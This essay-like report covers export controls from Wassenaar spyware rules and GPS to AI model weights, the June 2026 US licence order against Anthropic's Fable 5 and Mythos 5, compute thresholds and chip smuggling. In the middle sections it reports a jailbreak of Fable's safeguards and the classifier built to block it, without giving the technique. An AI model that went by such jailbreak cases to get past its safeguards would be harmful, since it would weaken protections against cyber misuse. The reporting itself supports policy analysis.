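In December 2013 the Wassenaar members tried to control spyware, which some governments were using against journalists and dissidents. The new entries defined "intrusion software" as software that avoids detection or defeats a device's protections, and that either takes or alters data or makes the device run outside instructions. They controlled the systems for creating, delivering and commanding this software, and the technology for developing it. They left out the software itself so that people with infected phones would not become exporters when they crossed a border.

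Security researchers objected that this definition also described their own work. A researcher often writes an exploit to prove that a flaw is real, then sends it to the company that can fix it. If that company is abroad, sending the exploit could count as an export of controlled technology. Under the deemed-export rule in the United States, a researcher might have needed a licence to discuss an exploit with a foreign colleague in the same office.

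The American draft of May 2015 made these fears worse by proposing to refuse most licences for products that could exploit flaws unknown to the software's maker. The draft drew more than 250 comments, most of them critical. That autumn Hewlett-Packard dropped its sponsorship of a hacking contest in Tokyo, citing the difficulty of complying with the Wassenaar rules. The US government abandoned the draft and asked the other Wassenaar members to renegotiate.

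In December 2017 the members exempted technology exchanged to disclose vulnerabilities or respond to cyber incidents. The European Union had applied the entries since the end of 2014, but the United States did not put its own version into effect until March 2022, more than eight years after the original agreement.

The revision solved much of the researchers' problem but could not make governments refuse licences. Italy gave the spyware company Hacking Team a licence covering dozens of countries in 2015, and revoked it in 2016 after leaked emails exposed its customers. Vendors also systematically set up subsidiaries abroad to get around restrictions, according to the Atlantic Council's study of the spyware market from 1992 to 2024. When export controls restricted QuaDream, an Israeli company, it used a foreign subsidiary to reach the European market. Israel is not a Wassenaar member but applies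 the Wassenaar lists, so its controls did bind QuaDream at home.

A spyware vendor is easier to control than PGP was, because its customers pay for continuing service. Phone makers keep repairing the flaws that spyware relies on, so the vendor has to keep supplying new ones. A government that shuts down a vendor can therefore cut off existing customers as well as new ones, unless the vendor can reopen in a more permissive country.

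### Satellite navigation and the cost of possible denial

The United States had complete control over the Global Positioning System (GPS), since it owned the satellites. Until May 2000 it deliberately limited the accuracy of the civilian signal to about 100 metres. Woodward and Rogoyski point out that the United States could still deny the service in a crisis after it lifted this limit, and that this possibility was enough to make others build alternatives. Europe funded Galileo, Russia revived its GLONASS system and China built BeiDou, at a combined cost of tens of billions of dollars.

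European governments feared losing access to GPS, but they also wanted a system under civilian control and work for their space industries. Still, close allies spent heavily to duplicate a service they could use for free, which suggests that the fear mattered. Galileo's first services did not begin until December 2016, so control of GPS gave the United States leverage for many years before the alternatives arrived.

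### Why controls on machines lasted longer

Sherman (2026) observes in *Why AI models like Claude Fable and Mythos defy traditional export control* that controls on software and data have historically fared far worse than controls on physical goods. But controls on personal computers also failed, even though computers are physical goods. How many people can supply an item, and whether a buyer still needs the supplier after the purchase, seem to matter more than whether the item is physical.

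| Item | Possible suppliers | What a buyer could do after one purchase | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Propeller milling machine | Specialist manufacturers | Make propellers, but not more machines | Leaked, then governments tightened enforcement |
| Personal computer | Manufacturers in many countries | Use one computer | CoCom freed most models in 1990 |
| Encryption program | Anyone with a copy | Make unlimited working copies | The United States lifted most limits by 2000 |
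| Commercial spyware | Specialist companies that can relocate | Use it until phone makers repair the flaws | Controls remain, but vendors move |
| GPS signal | The US government | Use it while the signal continues | Other powers built their own systems |

When machines are sold in breach of export controls, the buyer gets a fixed number of them, and the government can try to stop the next sale. Once a program leaks, anyone who receives it can supply it to others, including people who have broken no law and live outside the jurisdiction of any government enforcing the controls. Catching the person who first released it doesn't stop it from spreading.

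### Where the comparison with encryption fails

Published model weights closely resemble the encryption software PGP, since nobody can take either back once it is released. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) argues that export controls can still work at the right chokepoints. Frontier AI has more chokepoints than encryption did.

One difference between frontier AI and encryption software is what it takes to produce them. Zimmermann could write PGP on a personal computer, and a mathematician could devise a new cipher with pen and paper. Training a frontier model takes a lot of capital and thousands of scarce chips, so a government can identify the developers and regulate their hardware before any weights exist. The American controls on chips for China rely on this. Running a very large model also takes suitable chips, whereas PGP ran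 on almost any computer.

A hosted model resembles GPS more than PGP because the developer can withdraw it, as Anthropic did when the US government restricted two of its models in June 2026. The GPS case also suggests that customers will look for alternatives, as Europe did when it built Galileo. Woodward and Rogoyski expect allies to trust assurances about AI even less than those about GPS, because the models belong to private companies with duties to shareholders and creditors. Customers can also switch faster than Europe could build Galileo because open-weight models are already available, although few countries could afford to train a frontier model of their own.

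AI models also become outdated sooner than ciphers do. A good cipher from the 1990s can still protect a message, so a government that delayed its spread by a few years gained nothing lasting. An AI model falls behind as better ones appear, so a control that keeps a rival one generation back might be worth renewing. The Pentagon's Bucy report of 1976 applied similar reasoning to the Soviet Union, as Levin and colleagues recount. It aimed to preserve America's lead in critical technologies rather than stop Soviet progress altogether, and it focused mainly on know-how.

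This reasoning applies better to competition between states than to crime, because an old model that can break into a poorly maintained network remains dangerous until the network is repaired. The reasoning also holds only if the lead comes from things a government can control. Just Security argues that controls on chipmaking equipment still impose meaningful costs and delays, but can no longer determine who leads in AI while innovation spreads through open-weight models.

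### Are model weights speech?

Any American licence requirement for publishing weights would probably face a challenge like Bernstein's. The appeals court withdrew its ruling in his case, but another federal appeals court held in 2000 that the First Amendment protects source code. Rozenshtein (2024) argues in *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights* that weights are different because people use source code to express ideas to each other, while weights function mainly as instructions for a machine.

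Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, also conclude that the First Amendment probably protects a model's algorithms but not its weights. They still regard restricting the release of open models, or access to hosted ones, as a prior restraint. Lawfare, a legal publication, has published the opposing argument that language models have a clear claim to be "pure speech", which would make restrictions on them much harder to defend. Lawfare's *AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem* replies that a model's outputs are not really communication between humans, but accepts that some regulation of weights or outputs could be unconstitutional.

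Vagle considers it unclear whether model weights are speech, but argues in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* (October 2026) that any system for licensing them should include First Amendment protections. This would allow licensing to begin before courts settle the question. The withdrawn Bernstein ruling suggests what these protections might be. The judges objected that officials could refuse a licence under vague criteria, that a case referred to the President had no deadline, and that applicants had no meaningful recourse to the courts. A licensing system could avoid these faults with specific criteria, a short deadline and prompt judicial review.

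These protections would make a licensing system more likely to survive in court, and would limit arbitrary decisions even if weights turned out not to be speech. But a short deadline would put pressure on the people who test models. If they failed to draw out a dangerous ability in time, the developer could publish the weights.

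## What happened when export controls were applied to AI models?

Officials have to decide what kind of item an AI model is before they can require a licence for it. Until 2025 the American control list had no entry for model weights, so exporters had to rely on general tests written for other goods.

### Classifying a model

Control lists tie most software and technology to another controlled item, such as a missile or a radar. Software that the lists do not name is controlled only if it was "specially designed or modified" for such an item, and technology only if it is "required" for the item to reach the performance that puts it on the list. SIPRI suggests that exporters look for evidence at each stage of a model's development. A basic learning algorithm will usually fail the "required" test because it has so many other uses. Training data is better evidence, because people select and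 label it for a purpose.

Suppose one company wants to export a general chatbot, and an arms manufacturer wants to export a model that it trained on labelled infrared images to guide one type of missile. The tests would probably come out like this:

| Test | General chatbot | Missile guidance model |
|---|---|---|
| Software "specially designed" for a controlled item | No, it has thousands of uses | Yes |
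| Technology "required" for controlled performance | No | Yes, if the missile needs it to reach the controlled accuracy |
| Public-domain exemption | Applies if the developer has published the weights | Unlikely to apply, since the manufacturer keeps the model secret |
| Catch-all control | Applies if the buyer wants it for weapons of mass destruction, or for military use under a UN arms embargo | Seldom needed, because the lists already cover the model |

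Many models fall between these two. An off-the-shelf model that picks out vehicles in aerial photographs can help a traffic agency or an artillery unit. It wasn't designed for a weapon, so the control lists probably wouldn't cover it, and a catch-all control would apply only to certain buyers. SIPRI's Kolja Brockmann wants governments to state which uses of AI need strict control, and suggests new list entries for sensitive systems such as facial recognition. But Brockmann warns that controlling every widely applicable model would seriously disrupt trade and AI development.

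Enforcement is difficult even when the classification is clear. A model usually leaves the country as a file transfer that no customs officer sees, so authorities have to prove a violation through audits and digital forensics.

### The Diffusion Rule

In January 2025, days before leaving office, the Biden administration tried a simpler test based on training compute. Its AI Diffusion Rule added an entry to the control list, 4E091, for the weights of closed models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Exporters no longer had to determine what a model was designed for, but the test's accuracy depended on how well compute predicts capability.

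The entry left out open-weight models, in keeping with the usual exemption for public information. A developer could therefore avoid the licence requirement by publishing the weights, which would spread them much further than a single export. The entry also did not cover foreign customers who sent requests to a model on an American server, because the weights stayed on the server.

The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it was rescinding the rule, but the regulations remained in place until the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which the Federal Register scheduled for publication on 19 November 2026, formally rescinded them. It also confirmed that the government had never enforced the rule, so there is no record of how a general control on weights would have worked. The first real test of export controls on a model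 was an order to one company.

### The order against Anthropic

On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, two versions of the same underlying model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for general use. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a few partners in Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme for defensive security work.

Researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, had found a way to jailbreak Fable, or bypass its safeguards. The government learned of their report. An administration official quoted in Axios' *Scoop* (2026) said the government had tried and failed to get Anthropic to pause the release.

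At 5:21 pm on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick. According to *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), Lutnick required the company to get an individual licence before exporting or transferring either model to any destination or any foreign person, including foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. He threatened criminal and civil penalties but did not explain why the restrictions were necessary.

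The order let Americans keep using the models, but Anthropic had no reliable way to check a user's nationality in real time. It could not tell an American student from a Canadian one in the same dormitory, so it switched off both models for everyone that night, three days after their release.

Anthropic's technical staff met Commerce officials on 15 June, and on 26 June Lutnick partly relented. More than 100 American companies and agencies could use Mythos 5 again, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026). The exemption also covered foreign employees of the listed organisations and Anthropic, which made the control much easier to apply, because Anthropic could check a customer's organisation without asking for each user's passport. Lutnick reserved the right to change the list "at any time", as Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights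 limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reported, and kept Fable 5 restricted.

The government lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. Mythos 5 stayed limited to approved American organisations while Anthropic continued to "coordinate with the government" on wider access, so officials still had a say in who could use Mythos 5 after the legal requirement ended.

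### How serious was the flaw?

The government and Anthropic gave very different accounts. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) relays the government's version from David Sacks. He said that a trusted partner of both sides had demonstrated a jailbreak of Fable that enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon", and that Anthropic had then refused to fix the flaw or withdraw the model. The official who spoke to Axios said the order was also meant to keep the model locked down until the government had strengthened its own defences, perhaps within a few weeks.

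Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) described the flaw as narrow. The company had seen it used to find a few minor, known vulnerabilities, which it said other public models could find without a jailbreak. It objected that no frontier developer could release a new model if the government applied the same standard to everyone.

After two more weeks of work with Amazon and the government, Anthropic reported in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.7 had all found the same vulnerabilities. In one case Fable had also produced code showing how to exploit a vulnerability, and every model Anthropic tested could do the same, including its much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5.

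This comparison is the most specific evidence that either side made public, though it comes from the company with the most to lose. If it is right, the order did little to keep this ability from attackers, who could have used a different model. Officials may still have had reason to be cautious at first, since they couldn't know whether one narrow flaw pointed to a wider one. But that uncertainty better justifies a short pause than a worldwide licence requirement with no end date.

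It is also unclear why the order covered Mythos 5. The official told Axios that the jailbreak worked on Mythos, while Anthropic said it worked on Fable. Semafor reported a separate concern that Anthropic had given Mythos to a partner too closely linked to China, reportedly a South Korean telecommunications company. This concern would help explain why the first relief was limited to a list of approved American institutions.

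Anthropic fixed the reported flaw by training a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests to the main model. The classifier blocks the technique in more than 99% of cases, but it also blocks harmless coding requests more often. According to Anthropic, researchers at CAISI, part of the Commerce Department, tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. Another part of the department had treated the old safeguards as grounds for a shutdown.

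Part of the problem was the lack of an agreed way to rate jailbreaks. Anthropic is now drafting a scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. Its criteria are how far a jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much skill it needs and how easily others could find it. Such a scale would give officials a definite standard to cite when they intervene, although it would be used to rate the products of the companies writing it.

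### What had Anthropic exported?

Lutnick could act without a new regulation because BIS can send a company an "is informed" letter, which imposes a licence requirement at once and without public comment. BIS had already used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China.

In a letter to Lutnick on 18 June (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026), four members of Congress, two from each party, wrote that they understood the order to rest on a provision about foreign military intelligence. They asked what evidence the department had of such a use, whether other public models had the same capability, and whether the department had skipped the public notice that the law requires before officials designate an "emerging technology". The provision seems a strange basis for keeping ordinary users in countries such as Canada from using a chatbot, but it makes more sense if officials believed that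 nobody could distinguish those users from spies.

Even with a valid procedure, the government needs something that counts as an export. Rozenshtein considers whether the weights, the model's outputs or access to the running model could qualify.

The weights fit the law best, because they are the technology itself. But the weights stay on the developer's servers when a customer uses a hosted model, so a control on weights alone would have left ordinary users of Fable unaffected. Through the deemed-export rule, it would have affected Anthropic's foreign employees and possibly some of the people best placed to repair the safeguards.

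A ban on foreign nationals could seriously burden the AI industry. *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations of the U.S. AI Industry?* (Graylin and Rosenwasser, 2026) reports that up to 70% of technical staff at leading laboratories are foreign-born, and concludes that such a ban locks out most of the laboratories' engineers. This overstates the effect, because many foreign-born engineers have become American citizens and the deemed-export rule also exempts lawful permanent residents. Laboratories can manage some of the remaining risk with measures that universities and defence contractors already use, such as logging what staff do with controlled technology and limiting who can access it.

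Model outputs are a broader basis for control, because the same rules cover a missile design whether an engineer or a chatbot produced it. Just Security's *AI Model Outputs Demand the Attention of Export Control Agencies* describes tests by the Law Reform Institute on models from four leading American developers. The institute worked with a specialist in defence export rules and asked the models straightforward questions about several kinds of military equipment. Every model produced information that would probably count as controlled in at least one category. The testers did not build anything to check whether the answers were right.

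The article argues that the developer is probably the exporter in such cases, since it decides who gets access and which safeguards to install. Civil penalties do not depend on intent, so a company could be liable even if a user had tricked the model. The exemption for published information would cover many answers but not all, because a model can combine scattered facts into something that nobody has published, and a reply to one customer is not a publication.

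Developers can't easily comply with a rule like that. An expert may need hours to decide whether one document is export-controlled, and the answer can depend on the reader's nationality. A chatbot replies in seconds, and its users can lie about where they are. If a company blocked every topic on the control lists, its model would lose much of its value for engineering and research. The article therefore recommends strict expectations for the most sensitive subjects and looser ones for the rest.

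The output theory also does not justify a complete ban unless a model's filters are failing, because a developer that reliably blocked dangerous answers could keep serving foreign customers. In the June case, the government would have had to show that Anthropic's filters were too weak, which was the point in dispute. The institute found the problem in every model it tested, so the theory applies to Anthropic's competitors as well.

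The theory that export controls cover access to the running model is the only one that covers everything Lutnick's letter was understood to forbid, but it has the weakest legal support. Export controls have not traditionally applied when a foreigner uses American software over the internet. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend them to remote use of controlled technology. Rozenshtein takes this as a sign that lawmakers thought existing law did not cover such use. Anthropic complied with the order, and the government lifted it within three weeks, so no court has tested the theories.

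BIS avoided this difficulty in its November rule on chips. Exporters now need a licence to send advanced chips to an overseas data centre if they know it will rent large amounts of compute to companies based in China or certain other countries. Unlike a model that stays on a server in Virginia, the chips cross a border, so the bureau can regulate them in the ordinary way and treat remote access as a restricted end use.

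### Reactions abroad

Anthropic withdrew Fable 5 worldwide within hours, which showed how quickly a government can stop the use of a hosted model. European officials and other allies complained to Semafor that they now depended on decisions made in Washington. Axios reported that losing the models had set back allies' cyber defences.

Open-weight developers saw an opportunity. The day after the order, the Chinese company Z.ai released GLM-5.2 and advertised it as a model any business could download and run regardless of borders. A day later, Rio de Janeiro's city government published a model built on Alibaba's Qwen. The Japanese company Sakana promoted its Fugu Ultra model as "frontier capability without the risk of export controls".

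Graylin and Rosenwasser describe all three announcements as responses to the order. That is plausible for the advertising but not for the models, which their developers must have been working on before 12 June. They also report that on OpenRouter, a service that connects users to many models, Chinese open-weight models rose from under 2% of traffic in late 2024 to about 61% of usage among the top models in 2026. Most of that growth probably came from low prices and better models, since the order was in force for less than three weeks.

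The order may matter more for long-term decisions, such as which model a government builds its services on. Singapore already bases its national model on Qwen. Governments now have to consider that Washington might cut off an American model overnight. Running a downloaded copy of a slightly weaker model removes that risk.

### The "voluntary framework"

President Trump had signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June, ten days before Lutnick's letter. Reddy explains in *A Voluntary Licensing Framework for Frontier AI* that the order instructed national security agencies to build a classified benchmark for models' hacking abilities, and then design a framework for developers to voluntarily bring unreleased models to the government. The order disclaimed any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement".

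On 26 June, the day of the partial exemption for Mythos, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners. It said that the government had requested the limited release and knew who the partners were. OpenAI released the model broadly in July, after the administration gave what Axios called a green light. The same month, *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026) reported that officials were choosing which companies could use the latest models, although a White House official denied that the White House approved releases.

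The administration finished the framework in early August but did not publish it. *White House AI Guidelines Exempt U.S. Open Models From Government Review* (Ramkumar, 2026) reported that it asks for tests before release only from makers of closed American models with state-of-the-art hacking abilities. American open-weight models are exempt. People familiar with the framework told Ramkumar that companies and officials could interpret "state-of-the-art" differently. In October, *The Many Open Questions ...* (Conner, 2026) reported that it was still unclear which models the framework covered.

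Critics on the right and left consider this a licensing system in practice. *What Should Be Done* (2026), from the right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation, made the argument on 26 June, and Conner developed it in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* for the progressive Center for American Progress. The argument doesn't depend on showing that officials threatened OpenAI, because the company had just watched them shut down a competitor's best product. Industry executives told Ramkumar that skipping the voluntary review would be risky.

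The critics are right about the pressure, but the word "licensing" makes the arrangement sound more orderly than it is. A company that wants to sell H200 chips to China can look up the list entry, the performance ceilings and the policy for reviewing its application, while a model developer has nothing comparable to consult. Lutnick's letter set no standard for lifting the restriction and applied "until further notice", faults similar to those the appeals judges found in the encryption rules in Bernstein's case.

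Secrecy also makes it hard to know whether the government treats companies equally. Anthropic was already fighting the Pentagon in court over its designation as a "supply chain risk", and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth celebrated the June order. Rozenshtein notes that the government reportedly had no plans for similar controls on models with comparable hacking abilities. None of this proves that the order was meant to punish Anthropic, and the later request to OpenAI suggests that officials had a wider concern. But published criteria would have made it easier to dismiss the suspicion of punishment.

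Anthropic itself supports giving the government power to block unsafe models, as long as a law sets out a fair and transparent process. To end the dispute, it promised officials earlier access to important new models, quick warnings about serious jailbreaks, and computing power for government research. Conner wants Congress to allow temporary restrictions on a model, subject to public disclosure and court review.

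### China's draft list and open weights

China began building its own controls in the same months. In July, *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models* (Uren, 2026) reported that Beijing was apparently considering export restrictions on Chinese AI, including open weights. On 16 October, the commerce ministry proposed controls on 23 AI technologies, including some that involve models, agents and computing clusters. Most AI technology would remain freely exportable, according to *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (AsiaOne, October 2026). Until a final list takes effect, companies must register exports of the listed technologies in advance, according to *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (ChinaTalk, October 2026).

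The Chinese draft treats hosted models very differently from Lutnick's order:

| Measure | Closed weights sent abroad | Foreign use of a hosted model | Open weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diffusion Rule, January 2025, never enforced | Licence above 10^26 operations | Not covered | Exempt |
| Order to Anthropic, June 2026 | Licence for two models | Licence, as Anthropic understood the order | Not covered |
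| Chinese draft, October 2026 | Licence for deploying restricted models abroad | Exempt | Exempt if already public, with simpler licensing for open-source exports |

The draft exempts websites, apps and programming interfaces, so Chinese companies can keep selling AI services to foreigners without having to check users' nationality. Its treatment of open weights could matter more to the rest of the world. If a Chinese developer needs even a simplified licence before it first publishes a model, Beijing could stop the release.

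That is probably the best moment to control open weights. When the weights are Chinese, the United States has few of the chokepoints that Khawam considers necessary. It cannot require a developer in Hangzhou to get a licence, and a ban on downloads would be hard to enforce against people who already have copies.

American officials have considered pressure on the developers instead. Uren expected the administration to add some Chinese technology companies to the Entity List, which would require American suppliers to get licences before selling to them. Lawfare reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described sanctions as "on the table". It also reports that Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and more than 230 other companies and organisations warned against broad restrictions on open models. Washington could also act against American cloud companies that host Chinese models. That would inconvenience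 customers who rent a model by the hour, but a group with its own chips could still run the models.

Controls on American open-weight models would be easier to enforce but more damaging to the models' users. Just Security argues that developers would have to check the identity of everyone who wanted a copy, which would destroy open access without effectively reducing the risk from abroad.

Entity List restrictions work better against a company's next model than against its current one. If the United States listed Moonshot, the company would find it harder to buy American chips, but everyone who had downloaded Kimi K3.1 Pro would still have it.

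## Can advanced chips be controlled as uranium is?

Nobody can recall a published model, but training a new one requires chips, usually thousands of them. Officials can count chips and stop them at a border, and only a few companies can make the best ones. Hatz describes how several researchers therefore compare chips with fissile material (the uranium and plutonium that can sustain a nuclear explosion) and propose controlling the supply of chips in a similar way.

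Nvidia dominates the design of AI chips, and Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) manufactures them. TSMC prints the circuits with extreme ultraviolet light, using machines that only the Dutch company ASML makes. Each chip also needs high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips mounted beside the processor. Most HBM comes from SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States.

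A government with influence over these companies can act at several points. Blocking finished chips leaves the buyer short within months, while blocking ASML's machines takes effect years later, when the buyer's own factories cannot make competitive chips. The United States and its allies have restricted China's access to the chips, the machines and the memory.

### Chips and fissile material compared

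Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) check that states do not divert civilian nuclear material to weapons. The agency uses a measure called the "significant quantity", roughly the amount of material at which it can no longer rule out a bomb. This is 8 kg for plutonium and 25 kg for the uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium. An agreement on chips would need a similar threshold.

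| Feature | Fissile material | Advanced chips |
|---|---|---|
| Amount that matters | 8 kg of plutonium or 25 kg of uranium-235 | About 32,000 chips for 10^26 operations in 90 days |
| Stability of that amount | Nearly fixed, because physics sets it | Falls as algorithms improve |
| Suppliers | Enrichment plants and reactors, under close state supervision | A few private companies |
| Signs an outsider can detect | Radiation, and particles around a plant | Power and cooling equipment of a large site |
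| Civilian version | Reactor fuel, usually too weak for a bomb | The same chip |
| After use | A bomb uses it up | The chips can train another model |
| Useful life | Thousands of years or more | A few years, until newer chips are much cheaper to run |

Fuel for civilian power reactors usually contains less than 5% uranium-235, and no amount of it makes a bomb unless someone enriches it further. Slower chips, however, can be combined, so a buyer with enough of them can still train a large model even if an export rule bans the fastest ones. Epoch AI describes how Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, links 384 of its Ascend chips into one system, while Nvidia's comparable rack links 72. Linking more chips uses more electricity, and the chips spend more time waiting for data from each other.

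Unlike uranium, a trained model can be copied, so chip controls also have to take effect before training ends. After that, the developer can give copies of the weights to people who have never owned a training cluster.

### How many chips does a large model take?

A training run of 10^26 operations, a common compute threshold in AI rules, would take about 32,000 chips running for 90 days. This assumes each chip can perform 10^15 operations a second, about the speed of Nvidia's H100 from 2022 in ordinary training, but achieves 40% of that speed because chips in a large cluster are often idle while they wait for data. At that rate, each chip performs about 3.1 × 10^21 operations in 90 days (about 7.8 million seconds).

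An inspector couldn't rely on that number for long because it falls as algorithms improve. Ho and colleagues estimated in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (December 2025) that algorithms become about six times more efficient each year. At that rate, the same result would take a thirty-sixth of the compute after two years, or about 900 chips. If uranium behaved like this, the significant quantity would fall from 25 kg to 0.7 kg in two years.

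The answer depends heavily on the rate:

| Gain in efficiency per year | Chips needed now | After one year | After two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threefold | 32,000 | 10,700 | 3,600 |
| Sixfold | 32,000 | 5,400 | 900 |
| Tenfold | 32,000 | 3,200 | 320 |

Companies usually keep their training compute secret, so nobody outside the laboratories can measure the rate well, and outsiders have to guess. Forecasting AI Futures' *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, for example, quotes a speculation, based on Anthropic's overall supply of compute, that the company used around 10^27 operations for Claude Mythos. Anthropic now says public estimates for its models have typically been too high. If outsiders overestimated compute more for recent models than for older ones, efficiency has improved faster than their figures imply.

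A smaller cluster is also much harder to find. According to Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger*, a Huawei data centre in Inner Mongolia supports the equivalent of 81,000 H100s with 170 megawatts of power for its computers, or about 2.1 kilowatts per H100-equivalent. At that ratio, a cluster of 32,000 would need 67 megawatts and rows of cooling towers that a satellite can photograph. But a cluster of 900 would need less than 2 megawatts and could fit inside an ordinary server building.

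Better algorithms also help the owner of a large cluster. In two years, an owner who still has 32,000 chips could get a result that would take 3.6 × 10^27 operations today. A country that restricts its rival's chips may therefore keep its lead at the frontier, even though the rival can reach today's capabilities with fewer and fewer chips.

### Where to set a compute threshold

Compute thresholds are attractive because a developer knows before a training run whether the rule will apply. California's SB 53, a 2025 law on frontier developers, sets its threshold at 10^26 operations. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25.

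The higher figure already excludes some of the best models. Kaplan (2026) disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* on 4 December that Anthropic had trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, with fewer than 10^26 operations. backslashN (2026) writes in *backslashN's Shortform* that the count includes reinforcement learning, a later stage of training that rewards a model for good answers, and calls the disclosure "really bad news" for international agreements that depend on monitoring compute.

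It is bad news, but "most" allows for exceptions. The forum user Vladimir Nesov points out that Anthropic may have used more than 10^26 operations for its largest models, Mythos and Fable. Nesov guesses that Fable 5 took 3 × 10^26 operations and that newer methods could match it with a third as many. If so, a developer would still need about 10^26 operations, at least for now, to reach the level that alarmed the US government in June.

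Since June 2026, Anthropic has proposed lowering the threshold to 10^25. Its co-founder Sam McCandlish said relying only on the 10^26 threshold had left the Hugging Face break-in outside regulation, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). McCandlish expects the change to affect Anthropic more than most developers, because the company believes it trains more efficiently than its competitors.

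David Sacks objected that the lower threshold could impose costs on smaller developers and favour richer ones. EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026) reported that he compared it with the roughly 10^27 operations he associated with leading models. Kaplan's disclosure two days later weakens that comparison, because some frontier models turn out to be much closer to 10^25 than Sacks assumed.

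The burden would depend on the duties attached to the threshold. A run of 10^25 operations takes about 3,200 chips for 90 days. Renting them costs about $14 million at an assumed $2 per chip per hour. A developer with that budget can afford to file a safety report, but outside tests and long waits would be harder to bear.

The lower figure will also soon be outdated. If efficiency improves sixfold a year, a result that takes 10^26 operations today will take 10^25 in about 15 months. Regulators could keep lowering the threshold to keep covering models that are equally dangerous, but they would then regulate more and more developers whose models are far behind the frontier. The IAEA has never faced this dilemma with uranium.

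In November, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested a different measure, pretraining loss, which shows how well a model predicts text after its first stage of training. Laboratories would agree on limits and commit not to cross each one until they could understand and monitor their models well enough. Unlike a compute figure, loss reflects improvements in algorithms.

A limit on pretraining loss ignores reinforcement learning. Three successive models, Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet, had nearly the same pretraining loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's capability index, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026). Kaplan warns that a limit on loss alone could push developers towards more reinforcement learning, which has its own safety risks. Anthropic would rather combine tests of finished models, which have the weaknesses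 of any capability test, with measures of how well the models evade monitoring and how much they contribute to AI development.

### Four years of American chip controls

The United States has changed its rules on AI chips for China almost every year since 2022, and both sellers and buyers have adapted.

| Date | American rule | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | Licence for chips that combine high speed with fast links to other chips | Nvidia sold China the H800, with slower links |
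| October 2023 | Licence based on processing power, whatever the speed of the links | Nvidia designed the H20, with much less processing power |
| December 2024 | Licence for high-bandwidth memory | Huawei drew on stockpiled and smuggled memory |
| April 2025 | Licence for the H20 | Nvidia's H20 sales in China fell to zero |
| August 2025 | H20 sales allowed in return for 15% of the revenue | Chinese officials discouraged purchases |
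| January 2026 | Case-by-case review for chips up to the level of the H200 | Licences for about 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips, with few confirmed deliveries |
| November 2026 | Licence for chips going to overseas data centres that rent large amounts of compute to Chinese companies | Too early to tell |

The first rule did not cover chips with slower links to other chips, and Chinese developers took advantage of this. DeepSeek reported training V3, the model from which it developed R1, on 2,048 H800s, which were among the chips the rule left out. American officials extended the rule to these chips after a year, but buyers kept the ones they already had.

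The later reversals make the policy hard to judge as a whole. Nvidia sold no H20s in China in the second quarter of its 2026 financial year, which ended in July 2025, and its H20 revenue fell by $4 billion from the previous quarter, according to Geopolitechs' *Huawei Executive*. A few months later Washington was preparing to allow a considerably stronger chip. Chinese companies could not count on continued access to Nvidia's products even when they were legal, which gave them a reason to buy from Huawei that had little to do with quality.

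Export licences can give China more computing power than its own factories produce. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's output for 2026 will equal 880,000 H100s. An H200 has about the same processing speed as an H100, so if the licensed chips were all H200-class and all arrived, they would roughly match a year of Huawei's production. *China's AI Chip Deficit*, from the Council on Foreign Relations, calculated that exporting three million H200s in 2026 would give China more compute than it could produce itself until 2028 or 2029 at the earliest. Companies applied for licences for slightly more than three million chips, though for a mixture of models.

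### How many chips did smugglers move?

Estimates of chip smuggling differ mainly because researchers look at different evidence. One method is to add up documented deals, which gives a minimum because some deals are never found. In July 2025 the Financial Times used sales contracts, company filings and interviews to conclude that at least $1 billion worth of restricted Nvidia chips had reached China in three months.

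Another method is to estimate the whole trade from scattered evidence. Grunewald and Fist (2025), writing for the Center for a New American Security, estimate that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand chips were smuggled into China in 2024, with a median estimate of 140,000. At the speed assumed above, 10,000 chips could not complete a run of 10^26 operations in 90 days, while 140,000 could complete four such runs at once. The range is too wide to settle whether smuggling defeated the controls that year.

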